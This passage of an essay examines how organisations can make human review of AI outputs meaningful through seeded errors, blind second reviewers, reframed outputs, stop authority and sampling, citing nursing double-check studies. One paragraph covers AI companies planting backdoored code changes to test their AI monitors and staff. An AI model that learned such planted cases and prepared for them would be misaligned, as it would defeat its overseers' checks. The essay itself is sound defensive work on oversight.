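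For example, suppose a model is wrong in 4% of its outputs and a reviewer misses a quarter of planted errors. If the reviewer's mistakes were independent of the model's, errors would remain in 1% of outputs after review. If an audit finds errors in 2%, the ratio is 2, and the reviewer is missing half of the model's own errors. The reviewer may have come to share the model's assumptions, or the planted errors may have been easier to spot. Ghanem has not yet tested the measure on real reviewers, and warns that anyone who learns the planted cases can prepare for them, so an organisation should keep them secret and change them regularly.

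*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes a related measure for companies whose AI agents do research and write code. The company would plant flaws, such as a code change with a hidden backdoor, and report the share that neither its AI monitors nor its staff noticed. That figure would measure the whole system's performance, but it could make human review look effective even if staff only ratified the monitors' decisions. If the monitors caught 95% of the flaws and the staff caught none, the company could still report that only 5% got through. The company should also report how many flaws its staff caught among those the monitors missed.

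### Changing how the output appears

Mambila diviners find out whether an answer depends on the positions of the stick and the stone by swapping them. An organisation can similarly test whether a decision depends on how the software presents a case by giving the same 50 cases to two groups of reviewers, with "approve" preselected for one group and "reject" for the other. If the first group approves 45 and the second approves 15, the preselected option is determining many of the decisions.

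Changing how the AI words its output may also make people think more carefully. *AI Watchdog* cites research in which people distinguished good claims from bad ones better when the AI phrased its assessment as a question than when it gave a causal explanation or no feedback. A benefits system could ask "Does the payslip show an income above the limit?" instead of stating that the claimant earns too much, so that the reviewer has to look at the payslip to answer. *First Impressions* (2026) mentions an experiment on predicting diabetes in which an AI that combined explanations with guided reflection reduced overreliance and improved accuracy.

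An AI can also present arguments for both possible answers, as it did in one of the set-ups in *Confirmation bias*. A reviewer can't ratify both arguments, but may choose whichever is better written, and a language model can write a good argument for a wrong answer.

Showing reviewers the full output can work better than withholding part of it. In another study cited by *AI Watchdog*, people relied less on wrong answers when they saw part of the AI's solution than when they saw no explanation, and least when they saw the complete solution, which let them check each step.

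### A second reviewer

For a witchcraft verdict, the Mambila required two respected diviners with no personal involvement in the dispute. This made the diviners independent of the disputants, but not necessarily of each other. Similarly, a second reviewer of a model's output can have no stake in the case and still copy the first reviewer.

The best evidence on independent review comes from hospitals, although it doesn't involve AI. Many hospitals require two nurses to check certain medicines. In an *independent* check, each nurse verifies the drug and the dose separately. In a *primed* check, one nurse first tells the other something that may influence the answer, such as what the dose should be.

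*Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook, Li and Raban, 2021) reports observations of 298 nurses in a children's hospital. The rules required a double-check for 3,563 of the doses they gave. Only 36 of those (1%) received an independent check, while 92.5% received a primed one. Double-checking these doses was not significantly associated with fewer errors, but nurses skipped or cut short so few required checks that a modest benefit remains possible. Each check took 6.4 minutes on average, or 107 hours per 1,000 doses.

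Errors were less likely when nurses chose to do a double-check that the rules didn't require. The nurses may have asked for help when they had a specific doubt, which would have given their colleague something to look for. More careful nurses may also have asked more often.

Adding a second, independent check catches more errors, but not as many as one might expect. *Is independent double checking superior to single checking* reports a randomised trial in which 82 nurses gave simulated medicines with planted errors. Nurses checking alone caught 66.3% of the errors, and pairs checking independently caught 77.7%. If each nurse in a pair had caught errors at the single-checker rate and their misses had been unrelated, the pair would have caught about 89%.

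Some errors are hard for everyone to see, so two people will often miss the same ones. People may also try less hard when somebody else is checking. Nurses with less than five years' experience caught 26% more errors when working alone than when they were the first of two checkers. Working in pairs brought them no significant improvement, but it raised the share of errors that experienced nurses caught from 63.2% to 82.5%. The second check added about five minutes to each set of medicines.

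*Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 studies and found that interruptions, heavy workloads and a lack of available colleagues discouraged nurses from following double-checking rules. It also notes that junior nurses may hesitate to question a senior colleague, and that many studies count a recorded second check as compliance without assessing whether it was independent. It recommends requiring independent checks mainly where the risk is high.

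An organisation that uses two reviewers should hide the first reviewer's decisions from the second. It can then estimate how many errors both missed. Suppose the first reviewer finds 20 errors in a batch and the second finds 15, including 10 of the first reviewer's 20. This suggests that the second reviewer catches about half of all errors, so the batch contains about 30. Together they found 25, which leaves about five. If both tend to overlook the same difficult errors, the number missed will be higher.

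### Time, reasons and the power to stop

Reviewers need enough time to form their own view. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, the AI's advice influenced people's estimates more when they were under time pressure. But forcing people to wait is unlikely to be enough. Becker and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which a compulsory delay before answering didn't eliminate the extra misses that occur when targets are rare. Showing people which parts of an image they hadn't looked at didn't help either.

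Ghanem suggests comparing the time reviewers typically spend on a decision with the time available to make it, and watching the length of the queue. If there isn't enough time to review each action, he would have someone set limits on what the system may do and check a sample of its actions afterwards, instead of approving each one.

Accepting an output should also take about as much work as rejecting it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends that reviewers give a reason in both cases, that organisations audit cases where reviewers agreed with the system for rubber-stamping, and that overriding the system not harm a reviewer's career. The UK Home Office requires an explanation only for rejections. If it required a short note on every decision, accepting would no longer be quicker.

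The evidence for requiring reviewers to justify both accepting and rejecting a prediction is indirect. Beck's participants missed more errors when rejecting a figure took extra work, but no group in the experiment had to justify both decisions. Kasneci and Kasneci recommend that reviewers explain their decisions in their own words, but a reviewer can easily reword the model's reasons. It may be better to ask which page of the file supports the decision, because a manager can check the answer.

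A reviewer also needs the power to stop a decision before it does harm. Mambila diviners sometimes ask the spider whether witches are interfering with it, and if the answer is yes, they don't consult it that day. Kasneci and Kasneci similarly recommend that organisations decide in advance what level of failure will make them stop using a system. This makes stopping easier for a junior reviewer, who can cite the rule instead of having to persuade a manager.

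*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* divides the time from an AI agent's action to its correction into three parts: the time until a monitor flags the action, the time until a person reviews the flag, and the time until someone fixes the problem. Suppose these take one minute, three hours and twenty minutes. If the action can't be undone after an hour, the review comes too late. Hiring better reviewers wouldn't help, but blocking such actions until someone approves them would. Ghanem recommends regular drills to measure how long it takes to halt a system.

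### Finding out how decisions turned out

Mambila diviners learn to read difficult patterns partly from what happens afterwards. Organisations can record such outcomes more reliably than people can remember them. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that AI companies record whether a person reviewed each AI-written output, how much AI helped with the review, what defects the output had, and when someone discovered them.

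Suppose a company reviews every output and learns of 60 defects in a year. Reviewers found 12, staff found 18 after the review but before anyone used the output, and users found the other 30. The reviewers caught 20% of the known defects. Their true catch rate is at most 20%, because they also missed any defects that remain undiscovered.

The evidence is mixed on whether telling reviewers their results helps them learn. Caruso and colleagues found that people missed a larger share of rare targets when they got feedback after every image. A reviewer who approves 100 outputs and hears "correct" 99 times may mainly learn to keep approving. It may be more useful to show reviewers the errors they missed and the information in the file that could have revealed them.

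### What each feature costs

The table sets out what each feature is for and how an organisation could tell whether it works:

| Feature | Failure it addresses | Record that would show it working | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Judgment before verdict** | Reviewers adopt the model's answer | First decisions, and how often changing them was right | The time to do the full task; many people dislike it |
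| **Seeded cases** | Reviewers stop looking for rare errors | Share of planted errors caught, by type, and of planted right answers rejected | Writing realistic cases and removing them in time |
| **Reordered or reframed outputs** | Reviewers follow the layout or wording | Decisions on the same cases shown in different ways | Redesigning the software; reviewing some cases twice |
| **Second reviewer who hasn't seen the first decision** | One person overlooks an error | Errors that each reviewer found separately | Up to twice the reviewing time |
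| **Equal duties to give reasons** | Accepting is less work than rejecting | Time spent on each kind of decision; errors in a sample of acceptances | A short note on every case |
| **Enough time** | Reviewers can't read the file | Time spent compared with the time a careful check takes | More staff or fewer cases |
| **Authority to stop the decision** | Reviewers see an error but can't prevent the harm | Time taken to halt the system in drills; overrides that managers reversed | Delays, including some caused by false alarms |
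| **Feedback on outcomes** | Nobody learns which approvals were wrong | When each error came to light, and whether a reviewer had approved it | Following up cases, some of which never have a clear outcome |

An organisation that can adopt only one of these features should probably start with seeded cases, because it can use them to measure whether any of the others improves the catch rate. Seeded cases suit decisions with a clear right answer. Where careful people often disagree, comparing reviewers' first decisions with their final ones is more informative.

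### When to remove the review step

A review step that fails these tests may be worth less than it costs. The reviewer who missed all 40 seeded errors, for example, probably catches less than about 7% of real ones. If the model makes 10 errors a month in 1,000 cases and each error costs $500, this reviewer probably saves less than about $360 a month on average. Spending two minutes on each case would take about 33 hours a month.

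Checks that are only a formality can be hard to remove. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, an ethnographic study of children's wards, describes a rule that two nurses must sign for each medicine. The second check was "performative at best". One nurse said that staff had asked the children's service whether it wanted to drop the rule for oral medicines, which no law required, and that the service had refused without much thought.

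An organisation could spend the same hours checking a sample properly. Suppose a model produces 10,000 outputs a month, 100 of them wrong, and reviewers have 100 hours. If they review everything, they have 36 seconds for each output and might catch 5% of the errors, or five. If they spend 12 minutes on each of 500 random outputs, they might catch 90% of the errors in the sample, or four to five. They correct about the same number of errors, but the organisation also gets a good estimate of how often the model is wrong. If it can choose 500 riskier outputs that contain 30 of the errors, reviewers would catch about 27 at the same 90% rate.

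Ghanem also expects sampling to catch more errors than individual approval when there are many actions to review, but presents this as a hypothesis for others to test. The result depends on how much worse reviewers get when they hurry. If they can still catch 30% of errors in 36 seconds, reviewing everything would be better than either kind of sample.

Removing a review step that only ratifies predictions is usually the better choice when errors are easy to undo, something else can detect them, and the people affected can appeal to someone with the power to change the decision. Those people should also know that the decision was automatic, because they may be less likely to appeal if they think a person approved it. Where the law requires meaningful human involvement, the organisation must either make the review meaningful or stop automating the decision.

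The case for removing the reviewer is much weaker when someone could lose their liberty or life because of an error. Even a reviewer who catches 5% of such errors may be worth keeping while the organisation improves the process. But if reviewers with enough time and good information still miss nearly all of them, the organisation shouldn't use the model for those decisions, with or without a reviewer.
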